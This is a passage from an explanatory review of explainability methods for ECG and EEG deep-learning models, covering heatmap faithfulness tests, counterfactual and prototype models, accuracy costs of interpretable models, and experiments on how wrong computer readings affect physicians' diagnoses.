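A faithful heatmap must depend on what the network learned. To test for this, Arends and colleagues replaced the weights of one atrial fibrillation network with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step, they compared the new heatmap with the original.

The correlation fell for every method within the first three steps, as did the network's accuracy. For most methods, the correlation ended near zero. It declined more slowly for saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, whose maps still correlated somewhat with the originals after every layer was random. Part of what these maps show therefore comes from the ECG or the network's design, not from what the network learned about atrial fibrillation.

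According to Sarpong and Commey, saliency and SmoothGrad passed a similar test on image networks, while guided backpropagation failed. This may not conflict with the ECG results, because the image test required only that the maps change substantially, not that the correlation reach zero.

The last test measured whether the highlighted points matter to the diagnosis. The researchers took the 1% of points with the highest heatmap values, replaced them with estimates from their neighbours plus a little noise, and repeated this until they had altered 30% of the signal. If a method had found the points the network relies on, the AUROC should fall far below its original level of more than 0.95.

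| Method that chose the points | AUROC after disturbing 30% of the signal |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Saliency, gradient × input, DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

Without the points SmoothGrad chose, the networks did no better than chance. Without those Grad-CAM chose, they worked almost as well as before, so most of the information they needed must have been elsewhere. Arends and colleagues cite two earlier ECG studies, one of which also found that methods of this type often performed poorly.

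These figures depend partly on the kind of disturbance. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score can drop because the altered input is unlike anything the network was trained on. SmoothGrad may have an advantage because it picks out the points where small, noisy changes move the score most, and the test then makes small, noisy changes at those points. Grad-CAM highlights a few continuous stretches, so the disturbance is confined to those parts of the beat. The paper describes no run with randomly chosen points, which would have shown how much the noise alone affects the score.

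SmoothGrad did best on the tests of consistency between networks and of disturbed signals, but failed the test with random weights. These results may be connected, because any part of a map that comes from the ECG rather than the network's training will look the same for all ten networks and make the method appear more consistent. A developer who chose a heatmap for its consistency could therefore choose one that depends less on the network.

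### What one averaged beat hides

The Utrecht networks received only one averaged beat per ECG, so a heatmap for atrial fibrillation could at best show how they used the shape of that beat, not the irregular spacing between beats. A network that receives the full ten-second recording could also use the spacing, and its heatmaps might do better or worse in these tests.

The same problem affects two other diagnoses in the study, sinus bradycardia and sinus tachycardia. These are normal rhythms that are too slow or too fast, and a single beat doesn't show the heart rate directly. The networks may have estimated the rate from intervals within the beat that shorten as the heart speeds up. A faithful heatmap would then highlight those intervals. Cardiologists don't use them to diagnose either condition, so they might wrongly conclude that the heatmap was faulty.

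Beck and John also gave their network single beats in 0.6-second windows. For some atrial premature beats, one of their heatmaps seemed to highlight the remains of the previous beat at the edge of the window. These remains could be a sensible clue, even though highlighting them looks like a mistake. The previous beat appears in the window only when the next one comes early.

The study is also limited in scope, because Arends and colleagues used one network design and ECGs from one hospital, and ran the random-weight test on a single network. They adjusted each method's settings until further changes made no visible difference, and they acknowledge that this standard is not objective. They conclude that researchers should treat heatmaps as exploratory tools and test them for each task. The results support this advice more clearly than they support rejecting every method, because gradient ×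 input and DeepLiftSHAP passed the random-weight test and did fairly well with disturbed signals.

### Clusters instead of colours

Some researchers have tried to replace heatmaps while keeping the network. In *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) take the numbers that a network's last three blocks of layers produce for each moment of the ECG, sort them into 20 clusters, and colour the tracing by cluster. Many clusters matched a particular part of the beat, such as the start, peak or end of the T wave, although the network had not been trained to identify these parts.

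To test the method, they trained a second classifier that received only the share of the ECG in each cluster. It gave the same labels as the network 93% of the time. Most of the labels were negative and easy to match, so this agreement alone is not strong evidence of faithfulness. A similar classifier trained on the raw signal agreed with the network 79% of the time but found only 20% of the network's positive labels. The cluster classifier found 75% of those positive labels.

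On one ECG where the two still disagreed, the network predicted a heart attack with 99.9% confidence, while the cluster classifier predicted a normal ECG. The dataset also labelled the ECG normal, but a clinical review found signs consistent with a heart attack. A physician who relied on the clusters' label might have rejected a correct warning, which is the situation Rudin warned about.

Boubekki and colleagues tested broad categories such as conduction disturbances, not atrial fibrillation. They also compared the network's clusters with Grad-CAM. Cluster certainty was usually highest around the QRS complex, but for most labels Grad-CAM assigned more importance to other parts of the beat. The two measure different things, and the researchers say the relationship between them is unclear.

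### Counterfactual ECGs

Unlike a heatmap, a counterfactual explanation can show that a P wave is missing. It presents a version of the ECG with a P wave added, which the network labels differently.

Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025), in *UniCoMTE*, build these altered ECGs from real recordings:

1. The program looks in the training data for a normal ECG that is similar to the patient's and that the network labels correctly.
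2. It replaces segments of the patient's ECG with the same segments of the normal one.
3. It searches for the smallest set of replacements that changes the network's label to "normal".

For the 149 test ECGs that the network labelled abnormal, the program had to replace 2.93 segments on average, and most often two. Physicians can review two or three segments more easily than thousands of coloured points, but a short explanation may not accurately reflect how the network classified the ECG.

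Jang and Jo use a generative network, which draws a new ECG instead of borrowing parts of another patient's. In their example, the probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.0005 for the original ECG to 0.7712 for the altered one. The altered ECG had flatter P waves and irregular beats, which a cardiologist would look for. The height of its peaks also varied more, which is not a sign of atrial fibrillation. Because these changes happened together, the example doesn't show which of them raised the probability. Making them one at a time would help separate their effects.

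Counterfactuals are more faithful than heatmaps in one respect, because the program runs the altered ECG through the network and confirms that the changes produce the new label. But other changes might also produce it. Suppose the program in the multiplication example reports atrial fibrillation at a score of 4 or more. The patient's score of 6 would fall below 4 if irregularity dropped from 2 to 1.3, or if P-wave absence dropped from 3 to 1.9. Both counterfactuals are true, but a physician who sees only one would not know about the other.

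Li and colleagues also tested whether an explanation applies to other patients. They took a normal ECG that the network had wrongly labelled abnormal, found the replacements that corrected the label, and made the same replacements in other ECGs with the same error. This corrected between 43% and 58% of the errors, depending on the diagnosis. The lowest figure was for atrial fibrillation, which had only eight such ECGs. They did not report how many errors they would have corrected by replacing random segments with normal ones, so it is unclear how much of the success came from choosing the right segments.

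Neither method has gone through the full set of Utrecht tests. Li and colleagues did not repeat their explanations with retrained networks or random weights, and Jang and Jo say their evaluation was limited to a single use case. Counterfactuals pass the disturbed-signal test almost by definition, because the program that generates them keeps only changes that move the score. But Arends and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, and it is unknown whether ten equally accurate networks would produce similar altered ECGs for the same patient.

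### A misleading counterfactual can be faithful

Li and colleagues asked clinicians to rate their counterfactuals from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The average was 3.69, with the highest ratings for right bundle branch block (4.04) and the lowest for sinus bradycardia (3.11). One of the clinicians thanked for taking part is also a co-author of the paper.

Four of the ECGs received mostly negative ratings. In one, the borrowed segments were flat or distorted, probably because an electrode had come loose when the normal ECG was recorded. In another, the program removed the signs of a left bundle branch block but disrupted the PR intervals, so the altered ECG showed a different kind of heart block.

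The other two were sinus bradycardias. The network had labelled the altered ECGs normal, although the heart rate was still too slow, at about 50 beats a minute. Li and colleagues count these explanations as misleading because they don't correct the abnormality. But they describe the network accurately, since it did change its label without any change in the heart rate. They reveal a weakness that a more plausible counterfactual would have hidden. A developer would want to see them, though they might only confuse a physician.

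### Heatmaps for EEGs

The evidence for EEG heatmaps considered here comes from one study, which used them to examine a network but did not test the heatmap method itself. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Epileptic Seizure Detection on EEG signals* (Gabeff, Teijeiro and colleagues, 2020) used data on 1,212 seizures from 568 patients. Its networks read four EEG channels over the temporal lobes, five seconds at a time, and detected 90% of the seizures after a further step combined the results over time.

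To see which waves led to a seizure label, they used DeepLIFT, one of the methods in the Utrecht study. It compares the activity inside the network with its activity for a baseline and traces the difference back to the signal. They found that the height of the waves was the main reason for a seizure label, and suggested that the network would need data from more patients to learn more complex patterns. If they are right, the network could mistake chewing and movement for seizures, because these also produce large waves. Five seconds may also be too short to show the changing rhythm that distinguishes a seizure.

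But the heatmap may exaggerate the role of height. DeepLIFT multiplies each point's difference from the baseline, here a flat line, by a factor that depends on the network. Tall waves differ most from a flat line, so they tend to receive high values even if the network relies more on their rhythm. The researchers could check this without a heatmap by halving all the voltages in a seizure recording. If the network still detected a seizure, height could not be the main reason.

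Gabeff and colleagues also compared three networks whose first layers had filters of different lengths. All three had an AUROC of 0.87 on the five-second segments, but some had learned features that were easier to interpret than others. This resembles the Utrecht finding that equally accurate networks can have different explanations. Gabeff and colleagues did not include heatmaps from randomised networks or measure the effect of disturbing the highlighted waves. The Utrecht results can't substitute for these tests because they come from averaged heartbeats.

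## What interpretable ECG models lose in accuracy

A developer who distrusts heatmaps can build an ECG model that is interpretable by design. Rudin argues that this often involves no loss of accuracy, and ProtoPMed-EEG was at least as accurate as its black-box counterpart. But in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) built six models, from a black box to one that can draw the changes in the heartbeat behind its predictions, and found a considerable loss of accuracy with interpretability.

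The researchers used 1.17 million ECGs from 189,542 patients at a Boston hospital, plus 2.2 million from primary care in Brazil for one part of the training. The models estimated each patient's age, sex and risk of dying within five years rather than detecting arrhythmias. The researchers chose these targets because other teams often use them and they reflect many aspects of health.

### Compressing a heartbeat into 80 factors

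The interpretable models work from a summary of the ECG made by a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress a signal and rebuild it. An early version, which Kuznetsov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2021) described in *Interpretable Feature Generation in ECG Using a Variational Autoencoder*, reduced one heartbeat to 25 features. The Boston version works in four steps:

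1. Software combines the beats of a recording into one median beat, with eight leads of 512 points each, or 4,096 numbers.
2. The first network, the encoder, turns these numbers into a short list of factors. For each factor it gives a likely value and a margin of uncertainty.
3. The program draws a random value within each margin, and the second network, the decoder, redraws the beat from these values.
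4. Training adjusts both networks to make the redrawn beat more like the original.

Because the values are sampled randomly, the decoder receives slightly different ones each time the same beat is encoded, so it must learn to produce similar beats from similar values. Anyone can then see what a factor represents by varying it from −5 to 5, with the others held at 0, and watching how the decoder's output changes. One factor might lengthen the PR interval, and another might flatten the T wave.

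Training minimises

(difference between the two beats) + *β* × |information in the factors − *C*|

The information term measures how far the factors depart from a standard bell curve. A factor that always follows this curve carries no information about the beat. The limit *C* starts at zero and rises during training, so the networks encode the largest variations first and subtler ones later. The researchers set *β* to 10 and allowed 256 factors, of which 80 carried information. The redrawn beats typically differed from the originals by 0.006 millivolts per point.

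The simplest model then predicts age from the factors *z*₁ to *z*₈₀ with a weighted sum:

age = *b*₀ + *b*₁*z*₁ + … + *b*₈₀*z*₈₀

If the PR factor had a weight of 2 and a patient's value for it were 1.5, the factor would add three years to the estimate. For sex and death, a similar sum gives a probability.

The other interpretable model, SCAN (symbol-concept association network), is a second autoencoder that starts from the patient's age instead of the ECG. Its encoder learns which values of the 80 factors are typical of each age, and its decoder estimates the age from the factors. SCAN can therefore draw the typical heartbeat of a 70-year-old, which the weighted sum can't do because many heartbeats add up to the same age. When the researchers set a higher risk of death, the QRS complex in the drawing widened, the T wave flattened or inverted, and the P wave became hard to see. Cardiologists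 already associate these changes with a worse outlook.

### Where the accuracy is lost

The researchers tested every model on the same Boston patients, none of whom they had used to train the predictions:

| Model | Average error for age, years | AUROC, sex | AUROC, death within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, full ten-second ECG | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Neural network, median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
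| Neural network, median beat redrawn by the autoencoder | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small neural network, 80 factors | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Weighted sum, 80 factors | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN, 80 factors | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The first four models are black boxes. The error for age grows by 3.26 years from the first row to the last. Averaging the beats adds only 0.10 years, and compressing them adds 0.73. Replacing the small neural network with a weighted sum adds 1.66 years, about half the total, and SCAN adds another 0.72. For the risk of death, averaging and compression each reduce performance by 0.03. A median beat omits the heart rate and any rare events in the ten-second recording, and these may be more closely related to a patient's health than to age or sex.

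The small neural network did about as well with the 80 factors as the larger one did with the redrawn beats. So the factors still held the useful information, but in combinations that a weighted sum can't use. For example, a long PR interval might indicate old age only in patients who also have small QRS complexes. Patlatzoglou and colleagues blame the autoencoder for not separating the ECG's features cleanly enough. If they are right, a better set of factors would reduce the loss in accuracy, and the figures measure the loss from this method rather than from interpretability in general.

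The study measured the loss in accuracy from providing these explanations, but not whether physicians could use them. The weights in the sum are easy to read, but a physician would have to learn what 80 factors look like. The encoder that calculates the factors has about 1.5 million weights, so it is as opaque as the feature extractor in ProtoPMed-EEG.

### Disease or interference in the discarded detail

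The autoencoder drops small, fast and rare details even at its highest capacity. Patlatzoglou and colleagues give pacemaker spikes and the fine ripple from muscle activity as examples. A pacemaker spike is a real sign of a heart problem. Muscle ripple contains no information about the heart, but a network could still use it to estimate age if older patients in the training data trembled more.

To see how much the networks relied on such details, the researchers tested each one on the other's inputs. The network trained on original median beats did 9.15% worse on average when given redrawn ones. The network trained on redrawn beats did slightly better on the originals (0.73%). The first network must have depended on something the autoencoder removes, but the experiment can't show whether that was disease or interference.

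A test at another hospital can help tell them apart, because a network that relies on quirks of one hospital's recorders should do worse elsewhere. The Boston comparison did not include such a test, but a study of weakly pumping hearts did.

### Five measurements against a neural network

In *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect a severely weak left ventricle, one that ejects less than 35% of its blood with each beat. They used 40,994 ECGs from Stanford, each paired with a heart ultrasound. Standard ECG software supplied up to 555 measurements per recording. They then tested the models that could run on data from elsewhere, using 36,975 patients at Columbia in New York and 34,280 mostly healthy UK Biobank volunteers.

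| Model | AUROC, Stanford | AUROC, Columbia | AUROC, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Decision trees, 555 measurements | 0.92 | not tested | not tested |
| Weighted sum, 555 measurements | 0.90 | not tested | not tested |
| Decision trees, five measurements | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Weighted sum, five measurements | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Height of the T wave in lead aVR alone | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

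The model with five measurements is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose that a patient has a wide QRS complex and a heart rate of 90:

| Measurement | Patient's value | Published weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-wave height in aVR | −100 µV | 0.00369 | −0.4 |
| QRS duration in V3 | 140 ms | 0.0203 | 2.8 |
| Heart rate | 90 a minute | 0.0197 | 1.8 |
| Lowest point of the QRS complex in V3 | −1,500 µV | −0.000476 | 0.7 |
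| QT interval, corrected for heart rate | 470 ms | 0.00673 | 3.2 |
| Constant | | | −9.1 |
| Sum | | | −1.0 |

A sum of −1.0 corresponds to a probability of 27%. If the QRS complex lasted only 90 milliseconds, the probability would be 12%. A physician who sees that the software mismeasured the QRS complex can correct the duration and recalculate the probability. This fits the argument for interpretable outputs much better than 80 factors do.

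The loss at Stanford was 0.08 in AUROC. The decision trees with 555 measurements lost only 0.02, a difference that could have arisen by chance, but they contain 6,350 separate cut-offs, too many for anyone to follow. Hughes and colleagues concede that even a weighted sum of 555 measurements isn't easy to interpret. As in Boston, the models that lost the least accuracy were also the hardest to interpret.

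Hughes and colleagues conclude that simple models transfer better between sites, but only one of the two tests supports this. At Columbia, the neural network and the five-measurement sum both lost 0.06, so the network kept its lead. In the UK Biobank, the network did much worse than the sum. The researchers suspect a technical difference in how the ECG machines process the signal, but they tried eight ways of preparing the recordings and could neither find nor correct it. Only 96 of the volunteers had a weak ventricle, so the figures for that group are imprecise. The result still shows a danger of black boxes, since a hospital with the wrong type of machine might not notice that its network had stopped working well.

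### Diagnoses that physicians already make from the ECG

Age, the risk of death and weak pumping have no agreed signs on an ECG. But physicians define arrhythmias by a few visible features, so a simple model might lose less accuracy in classifying them. FactorECG, an autoencoder from Utrecht, provides some evidence. Van de Leur and colleagues trained it on 1.1 million ECGs and obtained 21 factors, according to *Quest for the ideal assessment of electrical ventricular dyssynchrony*.

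In 2022 they used weighted sums of these factors to make the usual ECG diagnoses, including rhythm disorders, and tested this method on 965 ECGs labelled by cardiologists. The mean AUROC was 0.94, versus 0.96 for a black-box model. The black-box model was clearly better at detecting thickened heart muscle and unusually low QRS complexes.

FactorECG also came close to the black box for a weak ventricle (0.90 against 0.91) and for death within one year (0.76 against 0.75). Two differences in method may explain why these results seem to contradict the Boston ones. For these two tasks, van de Leur and colleagues used decision trees, explained afterwards with SHAP, instead of weighted sums. They also gave the black box median beats, so their comparison doesn't measure the accuracy lost by averaging. The Boston figures suggest that averaging and weighted sums cause most of the loss.

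Averaging could matter more for arrhythmias than it did for age, because it removes the uneven spacing of beats in atrial fibrillation. Autoencoders don't handle full recordings well, because the beats fall at different times in each one and the resulting factors mix several beats together. Compression may also distort abnormal rhythms more, because an autoencoder learns mainly from common heartbeats. In the Utrecht data, the correlation between original and redrawn beats was 0.91–0.92 for normal rhythms, but only 0.62–0.70 for ventricular tachycardia and for ECGs suggesting a certain type of heart attack, both of which are rare.

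A prototype model can use the whole recording. In *ProtoECGNet*, Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs with 71 possible labels. One part of the model compares the full ten seconds with stored ECGs to identify rhythms, and another compares stretches of about one second to identify abnormal wave shapes. A third is used to detect changes that affect the entire recording, such as those caused by abnormal blood salts.

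| Labels | AUROC, ProtoECGNet | AUROC, black box |
|---|---|---|
| 16 rhythms | 0.906 | 0.940 |
| 52 wave shapes | 0.905 | 0.887 |
| 3 changes to the whole recording | 0.867 | 0.865 |
| All 71 | 0.913 | 0.925 |

Sethi and colleagues write that prototypes can scale to this task without sacrificing performance. That is roughly true of the 71 labels together, but the loss was largest for rhythms, the group that includes the arrhythmias. This gap is also uncertain, because the averages in the table count every label equally and a few labels have only one positive ECG in the test set. When the researchers gave common labels more weight, the gap shrank from 0.034 to 0.007, well within the margin of error.

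ProtoECGNet's advantage on wave shapes is also less impressive than it looks, because the comparison was with a network that treats the ECG as an image. When trained on all 71 labels, that network reached only 0.899, while one that reads the ECG as a signal reached 0.925. The signal-based network might have matched or beaten ProtoECGNet on wave shapes as well.

A cardiologist and an internist rated how well each stored ECG represented its diagnosis, on a scale from 1 to 5. The cardiologist's ratings averaged 4.29 and the internist's 3.59. Neither saw the stored ECGs beside a new patient's ECG, so the ratings don't show whether comparing them would help with a diagnosis.

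### More accurate models with worse examples

Interpretable models of the same type can also differ in how good their explanations are. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) trained a prototype model to learn recurring patterns from unlabelled ECGs before matching those patterns to diagnoses. They compared it with a model that, like ProtoECGNet, learned its prototypes directly from the labels.

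Seven final-year medical students judged both models on 20 ECGs that showed a heart attack, a bundle branch block or premature ventricular beats. They did not know which model had supplied the examples:

| | Patterns learned without labels | Patterns learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on PTB-XL | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| Prototypes rated good examples of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Matches rated convincing | 82.9% | 67.9% |

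The less accurate model had the better examples. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours patterns that separate the diagnoses well, even if people don't find them typical. The study included only ECGs that both models had labelled correctly, so the students' ratings don't show whether a good example would expose a mistake.

When the researchers trained the first model further on the labels, its AUROC rose to 0.911, which was 0.011 higher than the competing model's. The students did not rate this version, so its examples may have got worse as its accuracy improved. The 0.011 difference is about the same size as ProtoECGNet's overall deficit against the black box. Differences this small can come from the training method as easily as from interpretability, although a black box could also benefit from unlabelled ECGs.

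### When to expect a loss

An interpretable model is most likely to lose a lot of accuracy when the finding has no recognised signs and the explanation must be short. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* calls interpretability particularly important for such findings, including a weak ventricle and the risk of death. Explanations are therefore often most wanted where making them readable reduces accuracy the most.

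An interpretable model can improve on current practice even if a black box might be more accurate. Some patients with heart failure receive a pacemaker that makes the two sides of the heart beat together, and physicians choose these patients partly by their ECGs. In a study of 1,306 ECGs recorded before this treatment, FactorECG predicted death, a heart transplant or the need for a mechanical pump with a c-statistic (equivalent to AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome) of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for the European guideline criteria. *External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm* reports that FactorECG also outperformed the American criteria on patients from outside the original study.

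How much accuracy an interpretable model loses on atrial fibrillation may depend on the task. If the arrhythmia is present on the ECG, a model can check the same two signs as a cardiologist. Hughes and colleagues note that for conditions with simple criteria like these, neural networks have offered only slight gains over people applying the criteria. None of these comparisons reports the loss for atrial fibrillation separately, so a developer would still have to measure it. If the task is to identify, from an ECG with a normal rhythm, a patient who has atrial fibrillation at other times, there are no agreed features for a model to check. Hughes and colleagues cite a model built on simple measurements that did far worse at this than neural networks. Under Rudin's stricter rule, a hospital might have to reject a black box for the first task but could still use one for the second.

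## Experiments on physicians given wrong computer readings

Physicians in the Swedish clinics accepted almost half of the wrong labels, but they might have made some of the same mistakes without a label, and there is no way to tell from the records. Experiments can measure the label's effect, because researchers can show an ECG to some physicians with the label and to others without it.

### Labels without reasons

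Tsai and colleagues (2003) gave internal medicine residents, who are physicians in specialist training, two equally difficult sets of ECGs. One group received the computer's reading for one set only, and the other group received it for the other set. Two cardiologists decided which of the computer's readings were right. Lindow and colleagues report how often the residents read the ECGs correctly:

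| Computer's reading | Residents correct without seeing it | Residents correct after seeing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 53% | 68% | +15 points |
| Wrong | 57% | 48% | −9 points |

Without the computer, the residents did about as well on the ECGs it misread as on the others, so the misread ECGs were no harder for them. They would have read more of these ECGs correctly if they had not seen the computer's incorrect readings.

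On average, though, the labels helped. Since correct labels produced a gain of 15 points and wrong ones a loss of 9, these residents would have been better off without labels only if more than 62% of them were wrong. If 9% were wrong, as in the Swedish clinics, the average gain would be about 13 points. The average gain can therefore be large even when wrong labels lead physicians to make errors they would have avoided on their own.

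The largest of these experiments, *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), tested 892 people, including residents, cardiology trainees, nurses and medical students. Accuracy improved by 15.1% when they had the computer's report, and every professional group improved. But that figure combines cases where the report was right with cases where it was wrong. Participants also read the same 30 ECGs first without the reports and then with them, so practice may account for part of the gain and for some of the 52 seconds they saved on each ECG.

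Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997), in *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, used 40 pairs of clinically similar ECGs, with a computer reading on only one ECG in each pair, so their 22 cardiologists did not have to read the same tracing twice. Lindow and colleagues cite this study as evidence that computer readings save physicians time.

*The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* (Hillson, Connelly and Liu, 1995) found that primary care physicians also saved time with computer reports. Forty family physicians and general internists in Minnesota read ten written cases based on real visits, each with an ECG. The half who received the computer's reports spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG. They also agreed more often with the diagnosis from the original visit, especially in two cases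 where the diagnosis was uncommon and the report mentioned it.

Two of the computer reports gave the wrong rhythm. According to Lindow and colleagues, only 24% of the physicians who had the reports corrected one error, and 10% corrected the other. There were about 20 physicians in this group, so about five corrected the first error and two corrected the second. The physicians may have missed the errors because they spent less time on the tracings, but the experiment can't confirm this.

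### When a review adds errors

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, reports on 9,000 ECG readings by 30 physicians at a hospital in Brno, Czech Republic. Fifteen were training in cardiology and 15 in other branches of internal medicine, and all worked regularly in the emergency department. Each physician read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart. In one round they had no suggestions, in another they had one suggested diagnosis per ECG, and in the last they chose from four, of which one was correct. The researchers deliberately made half of the single suggestions wrong.

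| | Cardiology trainees | Other trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 30.7% | 42.3% |

The cardiology trainees accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the other group, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). When the suggestions were correct, the two groups were about equally accurate.

These rates make it possible to estimate whether a physician's review removes more errors than it adds. Suppose a program produces 1,000 labels, 90 of them wrong, which is close to the Swedish rate. The trainees from outside cardiology would accept 38 of the wrong labels and reject 114 of the right ones, leaving 152 errors, compared with 90 without review. The cardiology trainees would leave about 122. At these rates, review by cardiology trainees reduces errors only if more than 13% of the labels are wrong. For the other trainees,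 the threshold is 18%.

The calculation overestimates the value of review because it assumes that a physician who rejects a wrong label always finds the right diagnosis. Other features of the experiment have the opposite effect. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so the trainees had more reason to be suspicious than they would in a clinic, and may have rejected more of the correct suggestions. They also had no information about the patients. More experienced physicians might do better.

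The trainees were most accurate overall in the round with four suggestions. Novotny and colleagues think that a single suggestion anchors physicians to one answer, whereas several encourage them to compare the possibilities. They recommend that ECG machines print more than one diagnosis. The evidence for this is weak. One of the four suggestions was always correct, so a guess would be right 25% of the time, and picking a diagnosis from a list is easier than writing one down. All the trainees also did this round last, when they were seeing the ECGs for the third time.

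The idea may still be worth testing in a more realistic form. A printout such as "atrial fibrillation, or normal rhythm with premature beats" gives no reasons, but it would prompt a physician to look for P waves.

### The same reading, a different treatment

A wrong computer reading can affect patients even if it doesn't change how the physician reads the ECG. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes an experiment with 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine. After hearing a short case, each resident took a handout from a concealed stack, read the ECG on it and chose a treatment. Some handouts included a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischaemia (a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle), and the others had no computer reading.

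The wrong label had no significant effect on how the residents read the ECG (p = 0.62). But 30% of residents who saw the label recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through a narrowed or blocked artery, compared with 10% of those who did not. Even among residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia, 54% recommended the procedure with the label and 25% without it. Perhaps the label made them more confident in a diagnosis they would have made anyway, and so more willing to act on it.

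Everyone in this experiment read the same ECG, so another case might have produced a different result. Still, the finding suggests that studies that record only diagnoses might miss changes in treatment. For example, a physician who is unsure about an irregular rhythm might order longer monitoring, but might prescribe an anticoagulant straight away if "atrial fibrillation" is printed above the tracing.

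### Confidence and experience as safeguards

Wrong suggestions slightly lowered the confidence of the trainees in Brno, who rated it from 1 to 10. When cardiology trainees reached the right diagnosis, their confidence averaged 8.40 after a right suggestion and 7.76 after a wrong one. For the other trainees, the averages were 7.47 and 7.05. If physicians felt less sure whenever a suggestion was wrong, they could ask a cardiologist about the doubtful cases.

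But confidence only weakly predicted accuracy. The clearest relationship was among cardiology trainees choosing from four suggestions, where the correlation was only 0.23. Cardiology trainees were also more confident than the others when their reading was dangerously wrong, for example when it would have delayed urgent treatment. A rule that physicians seek help when they feel unsure would miss many of these errors.

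In the experiment by Kashou and colleagues, accuracy improved, but confidence rose by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2. Researchers therefore can't use one measure as a substitute for the other.

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong readings, but the clearest figures come from breast X-rays. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. To make the product seem reliable, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

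| Experience | Usual share of correct ratings | Share correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These drops are much larger than the 9-point drop that Tsai and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Physicians using a program that is nearly always right would have the same kind of reassurance for months.

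Hospital records suggest a less regular pattern for ECGs. At Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues found that physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of the automated reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. These figures don't show who was best at catching errors, because the physicians may have read different kinds of ECG and a change isn't necessarily a correction.

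### Ratings of heatmaps

The experiments above tested labels without explanations. Studies of explanations have often measured physicians' opinions instead of their accuracy, such as their trust (how willing they are to rely on the program) or their confidence (how sure they are of a particular answer). Both can rise while the physicians' readings become less accurate.

Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, showed three clinicians 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. The network looked for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. The clinicians first judged each ECG without help, then saw it with a heatmap and answered questions on a scale from −3 to +3:

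| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Was the heatmap helpful? | 0.66 |
| Was it clinically relevant? | 0.96 |
| How confident were they in the network's prediction? | 1.71 |

The clinicians found the heatmaps only slightly helpful but were fairly confident in the predictions. Their confidence may have come from something else, such as the network's agreement with their own reading. No group saw the predictions without heatmaps, so the study can't show whether the maps affected confidence.

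The network must have made some errors, since its AUROC was 0.872, close to the clinicians' 0.855, but these ratings are averages over right and wrong predictions. A heatmap that seemed equally helpful in both cases would be dangerous because it would support the wrong predictions too. The clinicians also noticed that the maps often highlighted leads I and aVL even when other leads showed obvious ST-segment changes. A physician might reject a correct prediction because the map highlighted the wrong leads.

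Heatmaps can also reduce trust. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* reports that two physicians, neither a cardiologist, became less confident in the network that infers a patient's sex after they studied its heatmaps. They had expected the network to react to the same part of every QRS complex, but most heatmaps showed no such pattern.

The researchers treat this loss of confidence as a failure of the heatmaps, but some of it may have been justified, because the network was wrong about a quarter of the ECGs in its test set. The physicians saw maps only for ECGs that the network had classified correctly, so the study could not test whether a strange map would alert them to an error. The physicians also asked for the predicted probabilities and the make-up of the dataset, which would have helped them judge how reliable the network was.

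About 93% of the maps for women were almost entirely dark blue, the colour for unimportant areas, compared with 60% of those for men. From this, the physicians suggested that the network had learned to recognise male ECGs and labelled an ECG as female when it found no male pattern. If they were right, a blank map correctly explained the network's reading for many of the women, but it gave the physicians nothing to check on the tracing.

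*XAI4EEG* describes an EEG seizure detector that uses SHAP to show which frequencies, electrodes and moments contributed to the label. These explanations cover more of what a neurologist looks for than a coloured trace does. The researchers asked users to assess the outputs under time pressure, which is sensible because an explanation that takes a minute to understand is of little use to someone who has only a few seconds for each page of EEG.

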